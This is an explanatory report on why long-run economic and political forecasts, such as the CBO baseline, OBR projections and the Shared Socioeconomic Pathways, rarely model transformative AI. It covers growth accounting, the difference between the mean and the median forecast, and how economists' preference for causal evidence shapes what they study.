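# Why mainstream economics and political science rarely model transformative AI in long-run forecasts

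## Long-run forecasts, transformative AI and the question of the omission

Governments, research institutes and universities publish long-run forecasts of economic growth, public debt and the balance of power between states, often to 2050 and sometimes to 2100. In almost all of them, artificial intelligence (AI) changes the economy and politics no more than electricity or the computer did. Many AI researchers and a growing number of economists think a much larger change is possible, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and they call AI that would cause it transformative AI. There is no agreement on why mainstream economics and political science rarely include this possibility in their long-run forecasts, or on whether they are wrong to leave it out.

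### A student's question

In an online discussion, a computer science student who had also taken courses in economics and international relations asked why long-run plans and forecasts hardly ever mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. The student noted that plans and forecasts to 2050 or 2070 were common, such as those for climate neutrality by 2050 or China's economy in thirty years. Yet some of those who expect AGI also expect world output to double within a few years of its arrival, or even within weeks. The student argued that even if they exaggerate, and the chance of AGI within three decades is only 20 percent, it should come first in any debate about economics or politics with a horizon that long.

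The student had three guesses and doubts about each. Perhaps economists and political scientists knew too little about AI, but then the first few who understood it should have persuaded the rest. Perhaps they thought any plan for a world with early AGI would be useless, and so planned for a world where it comes late, but then someone would surely have said so, at least in passing. Or perhaps the debate existed and the student had missed it.

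One respondent wrote that economics had become an empirical discipline and asked where anyone would find data on the effect of a change that has not happened. Another cited the lack of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations panel whose assessments give very long climate projections their authority. Others blamed the journals, which they thought favour established topics and clever technique over importance. A psychologist who had spent four years in an economics department wrote that questioning core assumptions, such as steady growth, endangers a career. Someone else called that a caricature and pointed to whole subfields that economists built by questioning core assumptions.

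In reply, one writer said that AGI was a minority concern even among computer scientists, so nobody should expect economists to be ahead of them. Another compared AGI with electricity from nuclear fusion, which does not dominate every discussion of energy policy, because no one has a working plant.

The people in this exchange offered only guesses, apart from a rough count of recent articles in one leading journal. The student's argument also skips a step. A 20 percent chance of an enormous change is a good reason to study the change, but whether a budget office should include it in the central number it publishes depends on what kind of number that is.

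### Terms

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as future AI that sets off a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The usual yardstick is now the Industrial Revolution's effect on the economy and society. Readers often take the term to mean something weaker, and Open Philanthropy later published a note just to stress that it meant an extremely large change, far beyond what people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "fourth industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, and called its own view very contentious.

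Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is based on consequences, whereas AGI is defined by ability. A system could match people at every cognitive task and change little for years because firms and regulators are slow, and a less general system could transform the economy while lacking many human abilities. Economists also define the terms slightly differently. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) define AGI as AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and they call AI transformative once it makes capital so good a substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. Their definition of transformative AI is narrower than Karnofsky's, but economists can write it into a model.

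In this report, a long-run forecast is a projection of an economic or political quantity 25 years or more ahead. Ten-year official outlooks matter too, because longer ones extend them. A baseline is the single central path that a forecaster publishes and others use as an input. A well-known example is the baseline of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for the US Congress. The CBO (2026) baseline covers 2026 to 2036 and assumes that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. In it, federal debt held by the public rises from 101 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. Real GDP grows by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, according to CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). Any change to the growth figure would also change the debt figure.

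A scenario is a described possible future, with or without a probability attached. A conditional forecast predicts an outcome on the assumption that a stated scenario comes true. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used both in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030 to academic economists and several other groups. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents judged for themselves how fast it would be adopted. Each respondent gave a probability for each scenario, a forecast of growth and other quantities under each scenario, and an unconditional forecast, all things considered. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4 percent probability. Given rapid progress, they forecast GDP growth of 3.5 percent a year.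 The median unconditional forecast was 2.5 percent, somewhat above the typical baselines of government agencies and private forecasters, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

### Growth accounting

Most long-run growth forecasts rest on a piece of bookkeeping called growth accounting. It starts from the idea that a country's output, Y, depends on its capital K (machines, buildings, software), its labour L, and a factor A for how productively people combine the two:

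Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Written in growth rates, with g for the percentage growth of each quantity per year, this becomes

g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1−α)·g_L

The weight α is capital's share of income, usually between 0.3 and 0.4, and labour receives the rest. Statisticians can measure output, capital and labour, but they cannot observe A, so they calculate A's growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. It includes new technology, better management, measurement error and anything else that more workers and machines do not explain.

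The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the American figures. In the private economy outside farming, BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives growth of 2.6 percent for output, 2.7 percent for capital and 1.1 percent for labour. The published figures imply an α of about 0.38, so:

2.6 = 0.9 + (0.38 × 2.7) + (0.62 × 1.1)

The 0.9 figure is TFP growth. The official figure is 0.8, and the difference is due to rounding. BLS reports similar averages over longer periods, with growth of 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 percent from 2019 to 2025.

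If AI added half a percentage point to annual TFP growth, it would nearly double the 2007–19 rate, and economists would regard that as a major event. Over 25 years, growth of 1.8 percent a year multiplies output by about 1.6, growth of 2.3 percent by about 1.8, and growth of 10 percent by almost 11.

A forecaster who expects AI to be useful in the way that computers were useful can add a few tenths of a point to g_A and leave the rest of the formula alone. Transformative AI would change the weights as well. In the long run capital tends to grow as fast as output, because people invest part of what they produce. Hold the number of workers constant and the formula reduces to

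g_Y = g_A / (1−α)

With capital's share of income, α, at 0.33, TFP growth of 1 percent gives output growth of 1.5 percent. If machines could do everything that workers do, capital would take over labour's share. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which capital's share rises from 33 to 95 percent, and land and other fixed resources keep the remaining 5 percent. The same TFP growth then gives output growth of 20 percent, because machines can build more machines, whereas investment cannot produce more workers.

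The result holds only if the replacement is complete or nearly complete. If production still needs an input that is in fixed supply and that machines cannot replace, that input eventually limits growth, however many machines there are. Economists call such a limit a bottleneck, and in debates about AI the word usually means a task that no one can automate. Much of the disagreement among economists who have studied the subject is about how many bottlenecks will remain and how much they will limit growth. Trammell and Korinek do not assign probabilities to any of their cases.

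### Three ways of leaving AI out

People who complain that forecasters ignore AI may have any of three practices in mind.

A forecaster can leave AI out altogether by extending past productivity growth without asking what produced it or what might change it. Most official forecasts used to be made roughly this way, but some of the most widely used no longer are. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), for example, now names the wider adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) as a source of faster productivity growth.

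A forecaster may instead treat AI as an ordinary technology. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes this case in a scenario called "AI as a tool". Output rises, but production still needs human thought, which is scarce and limits the total gain. Inequality rises for a while, then gradually falls back towards its level before AI. In the contrasting scenario, transformative AI makes human thought inessential, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and the owners of physical capital end up with nearly everything. The scenarios differ in whether people remain a necessary input, so a forecast can include a good deal of AI without including transformative AI.

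Finally, a forecaster may know that AI could bring a break of this second kind and still give it zero weight in the baseline, as is usually the case now. Such forecasters often also treat AI as an ordinary technology. They include a small gain from AI in the published path and mention the transformative possibility in a separate scenario, in a remark about uncertainty, or not at all.

Forecasters do not always state the assumption behind the zero. An economics professor, commenting on the essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, wrote that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a normal technology and a tool in people's hands. This is the impression of one self-described "doomer" and is weak evidence by itself. But the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main network of research economists in the United States, held a conference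 on transformative AI at Stanford in September 2025, and its organisers seem to have expected a similar assumption from participants. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that the organisers asked participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that the technology exists, and work out what follows for their own specialities. The resulting volume has sixteen papers, on subjects from wages to taxation. Some well-known economists therefore do study transformative AI, but their results are conditional on its arrival, and an official forecaster who wanted to use them would still have to supply a probability that it arrives.

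Giving transformative AI a weight above zero can change a forecast's average without changing its most likely value. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of AI that lifts growth to 10 percent a year, and an 80 percent chance that growth stays at 1.8 percent. The probability-weighted average is about 3.4 percent, but the most likely value and the median are both still 1.8 percent. It is correct to publish 1.8 percent as the most likely path. But if a finance ministry or a pension fund treats that figure as the average of all possible outcomes, it ignores the 20 percent chance without anyone having decided to. The dispute over the omission is partly about this distinction and partly about whether the chance is anywhere near 20 percent.

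Published estimates give little guidance on how much AI will affect growth. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 percent to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. A midpoint would mean little, and a forecaster who must publish one number has an obvious reason to stay near the bottom of the range.

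### Proposed explanations

Economists, political scientists and their critics have offered several reasons for the omission. One is that forecasters extend past trends, so a break appears only if someone deliberately adds it. Another is that economists place a high value on causal evidence, which does not exist for an untried technology. Some also argue that no amount of past data could settle what such a technology would do. Some critics blame journals, referees and the tenure process. Many economists reply that they have considered the case and expect modest effects. In political science, the explanations include a reluctance to forecast decades ahead and a habit of treating AI as one more factor in the rivalry between states. Others point out that AI has no authoritative body comparable to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Some think that long-run forecasters have not followed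 the technology closely, or find the idea too strange to publish.

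## How official growth forecasts are built and how much AI they contain

Official forecasters start with how the economy performed over the past few decades and adjust for changes they can already see coming. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a good case study because it explains its method in detail and its latest baseline includes an effect of AI.

### The CBO method

CBO uses its economic forecast mainly to project the federal budget and analyse proposed laws. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, describes the two models behind the forecast. One projects potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce. The other projects actual output, which rises above potential in booms and falls below it in recessions. Booms and recessions largely cancel out over a decade or more, so the model of potential output determines the long-run growth rate. CBO in effect runs the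 growth-accounting formula forwards, forecasting labour, capital and TFP separately and then combining them.

For labour, CBO projects the population and estimates how many people will work or look for work. It currently expects weak growth in the labour force. CBO projects that the share of adults in the labour force will fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, mostly because the population is ageing. Immigration is also lower. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that CBO now expects the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the decade, half the rate it projected a year earlier.

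Capital enters the formula as a flow of services, meaning the use firms get from their buildings, machines and software in a year. A dollar spent on a computer that lasts four years provides more service per year than a dollar spent on a warehouse that lasts forty. CBO adds expected investment to the existing capital stock and subtracts wear. Government debt reduces investment, because some of the saving that lenders put into Treasury bonds would otherwise have paid for machines.

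TFP is harder to forecast because nobody can count it in advance the way demographers count future workers. According to Betz, CBO uses a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years as its long-run trend, then adds the effects of any policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of that period.

CBO is willing to estimate even small productivity effects that have not happened yet, as long as it can identify a channel and find research on its size. It estimates that an extra $500 billion of federal spending on infrastructure would raise GDP by 0.12 percent in 2034 if the government cut other spending to pay for it, and by 0.05 percent if it borrowed the money. In its forecast, a surge of immigrants raises TFP because more scientists and engineers produce more innovation, but also holds it down for some years because new workers are on average younger and less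 educated. For the large tax and spending law of 2025, CBO (2026) even estimated the economic effects of auctioning radio spectrum.

Suppose, in round numbers, that labour grows by 0.3 percent a year and capital services by 2 percent, and that labour receives 65 percent of income and capital 35 percent. Labour then contributes 0.2 points to growth and capital 0.7. Suppose also that TFP grows by 1.1 percent a year in the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of the economy. That adds another 0.8 points, so potential output grows by 1.7 percent a year. CBO's published figures are similar, with potential GDP growing by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 percent from 2031 to 2036.

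CBO then extends the projection another twenty years, to 2056. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that TFP growth averages 1.1 percent in this extended baseline, which is the rate used in the example. Federal debt reaches 175 percent of GDP on this path.

A small change in TFP growth has a large effect on that debt figure. In 2025 CBO published eight alternatives to its long-term projections. In one of them, productivity grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster, and debt in 2055 is 113 percent of GDP instead of 156 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). Dynan and colleagues repeated the exercise on the 2026 projections and found that debt would be 39 percentage points lower after thirty years.

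Most of that gain, 30 of the 39 points, appears because spending grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security, for instance, raises retirees' pensions in line with prices, so people who have already retired do not share in faster growth. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let pensioners and public services fall so far behind. If Congress raised spending to prevent this, part of the gain would disappear.

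### How much AI the forecast contains

The influences on total factor productivity (TFP) that Betz discussed in July 2025 did not include AI. That October, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put forecasting TFP growth on the agenda of its panel of economic advisers. By January 2026, CBO was citing the adoption of generative AI as a support for growth in 2027 and 2028.

The summary of the February 2026 outlook also mentions generative AI, but without a number. The full outlook, which Dynan and colleagues cite, projects that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade. The think tank AEI gives the same figure for 2026 to 2036. Bove reports that, cumulatively, output will be 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI.

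These two figures are consistent. An extra 0.1 points of growth a year in three-quarters of the economy adds about 0.75 percent to output over ten years, and firms invest more when productivity rises, which adds a little more. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a boost of 0.5 points a year would raise GDP by about 5 percent after a decade, so a boost one-fifth as large would raise it by about 1 percent.

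CBO attributes the gain to wide adoption of the "generative AI applications currently in production", in a passage quoted in Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*. It expects these applications to make businesses more efficient and improve how work is organised. It expects this to happen gradually, because firms usually take years to build new technology into their operations.

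CBO's headline growth rate of 1.8 percent includes AI, but it hardly changed when CBO added AI to its projections. CBO projects that real GDP will grow after 2026 at generally the same pace as in its January 2025 projections, because some changes raised growth and others, such as lower immigration, reduced it. CBO has not published any figure for AI for the years after 2036.

Economists have criticised the 0.1 points as too low, though some evidence suggests that even 0.1 is premature. Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, would put in a bigger boost if he were writing the forecast now, but Columbia Gorge News quotes him as saying "I don't think anybody can know" the real number. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, calculates that slower growth in labour input can account for the whole of the recent rise in measured productivity,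 which leaves nothing for new technology to explain. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appeared small so far and that most firms used it lightly or not at all.

CBO's estimate of 0.1 points is defensible for the effect of existing AI as it spreads, given the productivity data of mid-2026. Those data are much less useful for predicting growth in 2036, because by then firms will be using systems that did not exist when CBO made the estimate.

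### Other long projections

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects AI's effects further into the future than CBO does. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI would raise the level of GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s. After that, AI is already used for most of the tasks it can help with, and growth returns almost to its old trend. Economists call this a level effect, meaning that the economy ends up permanently larger but does not keep growing faster. Transformative AI would raise the growth rate itself, at least for some decades.

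The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, project 75 years ahead. In their 2025 report, they assumed that output per hour would eventually grow by 1.63 percent a year, with 1.33 percent in a pessimistic variant and 1.93 percent in an optimistic one. Britain's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), assumed long-run productivity growth of 1.5 percent in its fifty-year projections of 2024. In November 2025 it cut its estimate for the next few years from 1.3 to 1.0 percent because British productivity had repeatedly fallen short of its forecasts. *The Long Game* (2021), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), projects growth to 2060 for the OECD's mostly rich member countries and the other large economies. It shows growth slowing from around 3 percent a year to about 1.5 percent as emerging economies catch up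 and populations age.

Climate researchers need economic projections that run to 2100, since emissions depend on how rich the world becomes. They mostly use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which are five storylines about the century. Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017) describe the pathways and their consequences for energy and emissions. One storyline describes a turn to sustainability, another rivalry between regions, and another rapid growth on fossil fuels. Economists turned each storyline into numbers by assuming how fast technology advances in the leading countries and how quickly poorer countries catch up. Average income per head grows by about 1 percent a year in the slowest pathway and about 3 percent in the fastest. Modellers updated the figures in 2024 but kept the five storylines. Researchers who forecast armed conflict also use the pathways, which have no probabilities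 attached.

In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), Müller, Stock and Watson fitted a purely statistical model to income per head in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. The model allows for a common worldwide trend and for groups of countries that move together. They used it to simulate many possible paths for the next hundred years, which gave a probability distribution for each country. They found these distributions very wide, even with more than a century of data.

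| Projection | Horizon | Growth | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline, 2026 | 2036 | GDP 1.8 percent a year from 2027 | Adds 0.1 points a year to TFP growth |
| CBO extended baseline, 2026 | 2056 | TFP 1.1 percent a year | No published figure after 2036 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 2075 | Up to 0.2 points a year above trend | Level effect of 3.7 percent by 2075 |
| Social Security trustees, 2025 | 2099 | Output per hour 1.63 percent a year | No separate effect |
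| OBR, 2024 | About 50 years | Output per hour 1.5 percent a year | No separate effect |
| OECD, 2021 | 2060 | GDP slowing from about 3 to 1.5 percent a year | No separate effect |
| Shared Socioeconomic Pathways | 2100 | World income per head 1 to 3 percent a year | None in the storylines |
| Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022 | 100 years | A probability distribution for each country | Only what past growth implies |

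The rates measure different things, since GDP growth includes growth in the number of workers and growth in output per hour does not. Even so, none of the rates in the table is close to the double-digit growth that some economists derive for transformative AI. The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be, because they use similar models and much the same twentieth-century data, and so would all miss the same break in the trend.

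### How a break stays out

Forecasts based on past averages respond slowly to change. If annual TFP growth jumped from 1 to 5 percent, a 25-year average with equal weights would rise by 0.16 percentage points after one year and 0.8 after five. Giving recent years more weight would speed this up, but the estimated trend would still lag well behind actual growth.

Forecasters have good reason to accept the lag, because productivity figures are very noisy. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reports that US productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent since 1948 and has reached 7.2 percent, yet the longest run at 3 percent or better lasted only 12 months. A forecaster who had treated each spurt as the start of a lasting increase would have been wrong every time. However, discounting these spurts would also delay recognition of a lasting increase if one occurred.

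CBO could get around the lag by adding a large AI effect to the trend, as it adds effects for infrastructure and immigration. But the AI effect it has added covers the applications in production when it wrote the forecast, which reflects economic developments up to 3 December 2025. So the baseline describes how firms will gradually adopt the AI of late 2025 over the following ten years.

CBO's treatment of technology resembles its assumption that tax and spending laws will stay as they are. The law requires that assumption, even when Congress is widely expected to change those laws, but CBO chose its approach to technology without a similar requirement.

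The 25-year trend includes the gains from many technologies that arrived during those years, so the forecast implicitly assumes that new inventions will keep coming at about the usual rate. Quartz reports that CBO considered whether AI could speed up the development of new products and tasks or just keep innovation going at the pace of the past two decades. In the second case, the trend already includes future AI, and adding it separately would count it twice. Dynan and colleagues also suggest that AI's contribution might make up for smaller contributions from other technologies, as seems to have happened over the past 150 years of fairly steady growth. This reasoning works well for AI as an ordinary technology, but it is little help in forecasting the effects of AI that can replace most workers, because no invention in the 25-year trend did that.

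The last obstacle is that CBO tries to place its projections in the middle of the outcomes it considers likely. A forecaster who follows that rule and thinks transformative AI is unlikely will leave it out of the central projection, however large its effect would be.

### When leaving out an unlikely case matters

How much this costs depends on the use of the number and on what happens in the unlikely case. Suppose there is an 86 percent chance that output grows by 2 percent a year for the next 25 years, and a 14 percent chance that it grows by 20 percent. The median outcome is growth of 2 percent, which multiplies output by 1.02²⁵, or 1.64. The mean is

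0.86 × 1.02²⁵ + 0.14 × 1.20²⁵ = 1.41 + 13.36 = 14.8

Mean output is nine times the median, and nearly all of it comes from the case that probably will not happen.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues that the 14 percent comes from, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent a year if AI advanced rapidly. Using that growth rate for the unlikely case, with the probabilities unchanged, lowers the mean to 1.74, barely above the median.

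| Growth in the 14 percent case | Output after 25 years in that case | Mean output | Median output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent a year | 2.4 times today's | 1.74 times | 1.64 times |
| 10 percent a year | 10.8 times | 2.9 times | 1.64 times |
| 20 percent a year | 95 times | 14.8 times | 1.64 times |

A mean of 1.74 corresponds to steady growth of about 2.2 percent a year. If these economists are right about the effect of rapid AI progress, leaving it out lowers the forecast by about 0.2 percentage points a year, well within the normal range of disagreement between forecasters. The omission is serious only if growth in the unlikely case is far above anything in the historical record.

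The size of the effect can matter more than its probability. A 1 percent chance of 20 percent growth gives a mean of 2.6, higher than a 14 percent chance of 3.5 percent growth. Timing also matters. With a 14 percent chance of 20 percent growth, the mean drops from 14.8 to 2.6 if the fast growth lasts only ten years and follows fifteen ordinary ones. Arguments that consider only the probability of transformative AI therefore omit most of what a forecaster would need to know.

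The example also shows why a budget office should not publish only the mean, which is 14.8 times today's output. Output does not reach that level in either case, so a finance minister who planned for it would be far too optimistic if growth stayed at 2 percent and far too cautious if it rose to 20 percent.

### The case for a neutral path

A budget office has another reason to keep its central projection conventional. Legislators from rival parties use the CBO baseline as the common starting point for arguments about what a law costs, which works only if the baseline doesn't depend heavily on one person's guess and others could roughly reproduce it with the same data and method. A 25-year average meets both conditions, unlike a judgement about when machines will be able to do most human work.

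An administration that wants to cut taxes has an obvious interest in forecasting a productivity boom. AEI notes that the Trump administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, while CBO expects 1.8 percent. After ten years the economy would be about 12 percent larger on the administration's forecast than on CBO's, and deficits would look much easier to manage. The American Action Forum describes the administration as betting on a future very different from the past. Requiring strong evidence before departing from the trend is one way to keep such political interests out of the baseline.

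This is a convincing defence of the central path, but it does not explain why the alternatives that forecasters publish beside it are so mild. In April 2026, CBO tested how its budget projections would change under four economic scenarios. All four made the ten-year deficit larger, by $166 billion to $379 billion. The projected deficit for those years totals $24.4 trillion, so even the worst scenario changed it by less than 2 percent.

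Economists outside government who write about AI and the budget also stay fairly close to the baseline. Dynan and colleagues describe their fourth scenario as having "more profound effects". In it, TFP grows 1 percentage point a year faster than CBO projects, 6 percent of workers lose their jobs, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Even so, output after thirty years would be only about a third higher than in the baseline. They assign no probabilities to their scenarios, a task they consider exceedingly difficult. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, model what they call a once-in-a-generation productivity shock. It could cut annual deficits from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP, though longer lives, lower taxes on capital than on wages and other side effects could offset more than half of that reduction. They also found that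 the assumed growth rate has by far the largest effect on the deficit, so higher rates would be worth modeling.

CBO could publish a scenario with growth of 10 percent a year without compromising its neutral baseline, by keeping the two separate as it did with the eight alternatives of 2025. The practical obstacle is that CBO would have to rebuild much of its budget model to say anything useful. Its estimates of how tax revenue, interest rates and benefits respond to the economy come from conditions far from 10 percent growth. And if wages lost most of their share of income, revenue from the income tax and the payroll tax that funds Social Security would shrink relative to the economy.

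### Would uncertainty ranges be enough?

Forecasters can reply that they never claimed the central path was certain. CBO publishes ranges around many of its figures. It estimates about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation near 2 percent, that is roughly 0.7 to 3.1 percent in real terms. The administration's 3.0 percent is just inside that range, and the 3.5 percent from the survey of economists is above it.

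A two-thirds range leaves out a third of the probability. If half of that third lies above the range, CBO allows about a one-in-six chance that nominal growth will exceed 5.1 percent. A 14 percent chance of explosive growth would fit within that sixth without contradicting anything CBO has published, but a reader cannot tell whether it is there. "Above 5.1 percent" could mean 5.5 percent or 25 percent, and the mean depends heavily on which it is, as the example showed.

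A 90 or 95 percent range would be more informative, but forecasters usually base such ranges on their past errors or on how much growth has varied. Neither record contains a modern economy whose growth rose tenfold. Müller, Stock and Watson's distribution is much wider than CBO's range and covers a full century, but it has the same limitation. Their data include world wars, depressions and the rapid catch-up of countries such as South Korea, but they begin in 1900. By then the Industrial Revolution was over in the leading economies, where income per head went on to grow at a fairly steady rate for more than a hundred years. A model estimated on this period will assign almost no probability to a lasting acceleration at the technological frontier, and publishing a wider range will not change that unless the forecaster uses information from outside the growth record.

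## The preference for causal evidence in economics

Most economic research on AI measures the effects of tools that firms already use, partly because economists strongly prefer research that can show cause and effect. Some economists think this preference has gone too far and keeps their colleagues from studying advanced AI.

### How a causal design works

Causal identification means using a research design, such as an experiment, to separate the effect of one factor from the effects of everything else that changed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did this in *Generative AI at Work*, a study of a software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant to suggest replies during chats with customers. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare staff who had it with staff still waiting for it. Comparing only each person's work before and after would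 have exaggerated the benefit if staff were improving anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who received the assistant went from solving 1.9 problems an hour to 2.3, while those still waiting went from 1.8 to 1.9. The effect of the assistant is then

(2.3 − 1.9) − (1.9 − 1.8) = 0.3 problems an hour

Without the assistant, the first group would presumably have reached 2.0, so the assistant raised their output by 15 percent. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the assistant. Researchers look for support for that assumption by checking whether the groups' output followed parallel trends beforehand. The real estimate, from 5,172 workers, was also an average gain of 15 percent, with the largest gains among less experienced staff.

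In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups being compared are likely to be similar in other ways. In a natural experiment, researchers use a change they did not arrange, such as a new law that applies on only one side of a border. Both methods compare people or places affected by something with others that are not, so neither can measure the effects of AI that nobody has built.

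### The spread of causal methods

Research designs meant to isolate cause and effect were rare in economics before the 1990s. In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer complained that researchers could get very different results from the same data by changing the variables in their statistical models, and that few economists took each other's findings seriously. Angrist and Pischke replied in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010) that better research designs had solved much of the problem. Economists now usually call this change the "credibility revolution", after the paper's title. In 2021 Angrist shared the Nobel prize in economics with David Card and Guido Imbens for work on natural experiments and what researchers can conclude from them.

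Currie, Kleven and Zwiers (2019) later measured this change in *Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics* by searching the text of 10,324 working papers in applied microeconomics, which covers subjects such as jobs, health and education. Between 1980 and 2018, the share that referred to causal identification rose from about 4 to 50 percent. By the end of that period, over 40 percent mentioned an experiment or natural experiment, as did about 35 percent of applied papers in the top five journals, which count most for tenure and promotion. Applied microeconomics had by then grown to about three-quarters of what those journals published.

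*Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2024) extended the search to other fields and to May 2024. By then, about 55 percent of applied microeconomics papers mentioned an experimental or similar method, compared with 38 percent in finance and just over 30 percent in a group combining macroeconomics with several smaller fields.

A word search has an obvious weakness, since a paper can mention a method without using it. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Causal Claims in Economics*, tried to avoid this by having a language model extract the individual claims from 44,852 working papers and record the evidence for each one. On average, 7.7 percent of a paper's claims had a causal design behind them in 1990. By 2020 it was 31.7 percent. The increase varied greatly by field:

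| Field | Claims with a causal design, before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 9.7 percent | 41.9 percent |
| Urban | 9.0 percent | 37.4 percent |
| Development | 6.9 percent | 37.2 percent |
| Finance | 6.6 percent | 22.1 percent |
| Macroeconomics | 6.3 percent | 12.9 percent |

Macroeconomists, who would be the natural people to forecast AI's effect on growth, have changed much less than economists in other fields. About half of the macroeconomics papers in the sample were theoretical or otherwise not empirical.

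Garg and Fetzer also found that papers with more causal claims were more likely to appear in a top-five journal. The average chance was 11.35 percent, and it was 1.36 percentage points higher for papers with twice as many causal claims. Papers that linked two concepts for the first time were also more likely to appear in one, but only if they used a causal design to make the link. Without a causal design, new links had little or a negative association with top-five publication. These are correlations, and the economists who use causal designs may also have better data or more influential colleagues.

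### Hard and soft research

Nobel laureate George Akerlof thinks such rewards distort what economists study. His *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) argues that the profession favours "hard" research over "soft", and so neglects important problems that are difficult to study with hard methods. Physics is at the hard end of this scale and history at the soft end. Quantitative methods count as harder than qualitative ones, and economists see causal identification as particularly hard, according to Central Banking's *Akerlof warns economics is biased against methods seen as 'soft'*.

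Ilan Noy and Shakked Noy apply this argument to AI in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics* (2022). The paper is mainly about longtermism, the view that our effects on the very distant future should be a prominent consideration in decisions, but most of its argument applies equally to forecasts for 2050.

By one account, almost all academic papers in economics belong to one of three kinds. A theory paper uses mathematics to describe a mechanism or a way of thinking about a problem, as generally as possible. For example, Akerlof's most famous paper, "The Market for 'Lemons'", showed how a market can collapse when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of the goods. An empirical paper estimates the effect of one thing on another, and editors often judge it more by the strength of its causal design than by the importance of its question. A structural paper models how people and firms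 behave, takes the model's parameters from data, and uses the model to work out what would happen under a different policy.

Economists also restrict the use of interviews, case studies and focus groups, which other social scientists use as evidence. These can motivate a paper or help to interpret its results, but they cannot be its main evidence. Books, interdisciplinary research and highly speculative work are acceptable but do little for an economist's career.

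Noy and Noy list questions that economists find hard to study under these norms, including how economic growth is most likely to develop over the rest of this century. In their view, economists generally have little interest in using evidence to forecast important trends, although the public imagines that they spend all day predicting recessions.

### A paper on the growth effects of future AI

Suppose an economist wants to estimate how fast the US economy would grow in the 2040s if AI could do nearly all office work.

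The project would start well as a theory paper, because journals publish general, precise results such as a proof that growth accelerates once machines can fully replace workers. But an estimate for the United States in the 2040s also needs assumptions about when the AI arrives, how many chips are available to run it and what regulators allow. Each assumption makes the paper less general and gives referees something else to dispute. Without them, the paper can still show that growth could accelerate, but not when or by how much.

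An empirical paper could not estimate the effects of transformative AI, because no country has had it. An economist could use a good causal design to study industrial robots instead, but the result would be an estimate of the effect of robots, not of transformative AI.

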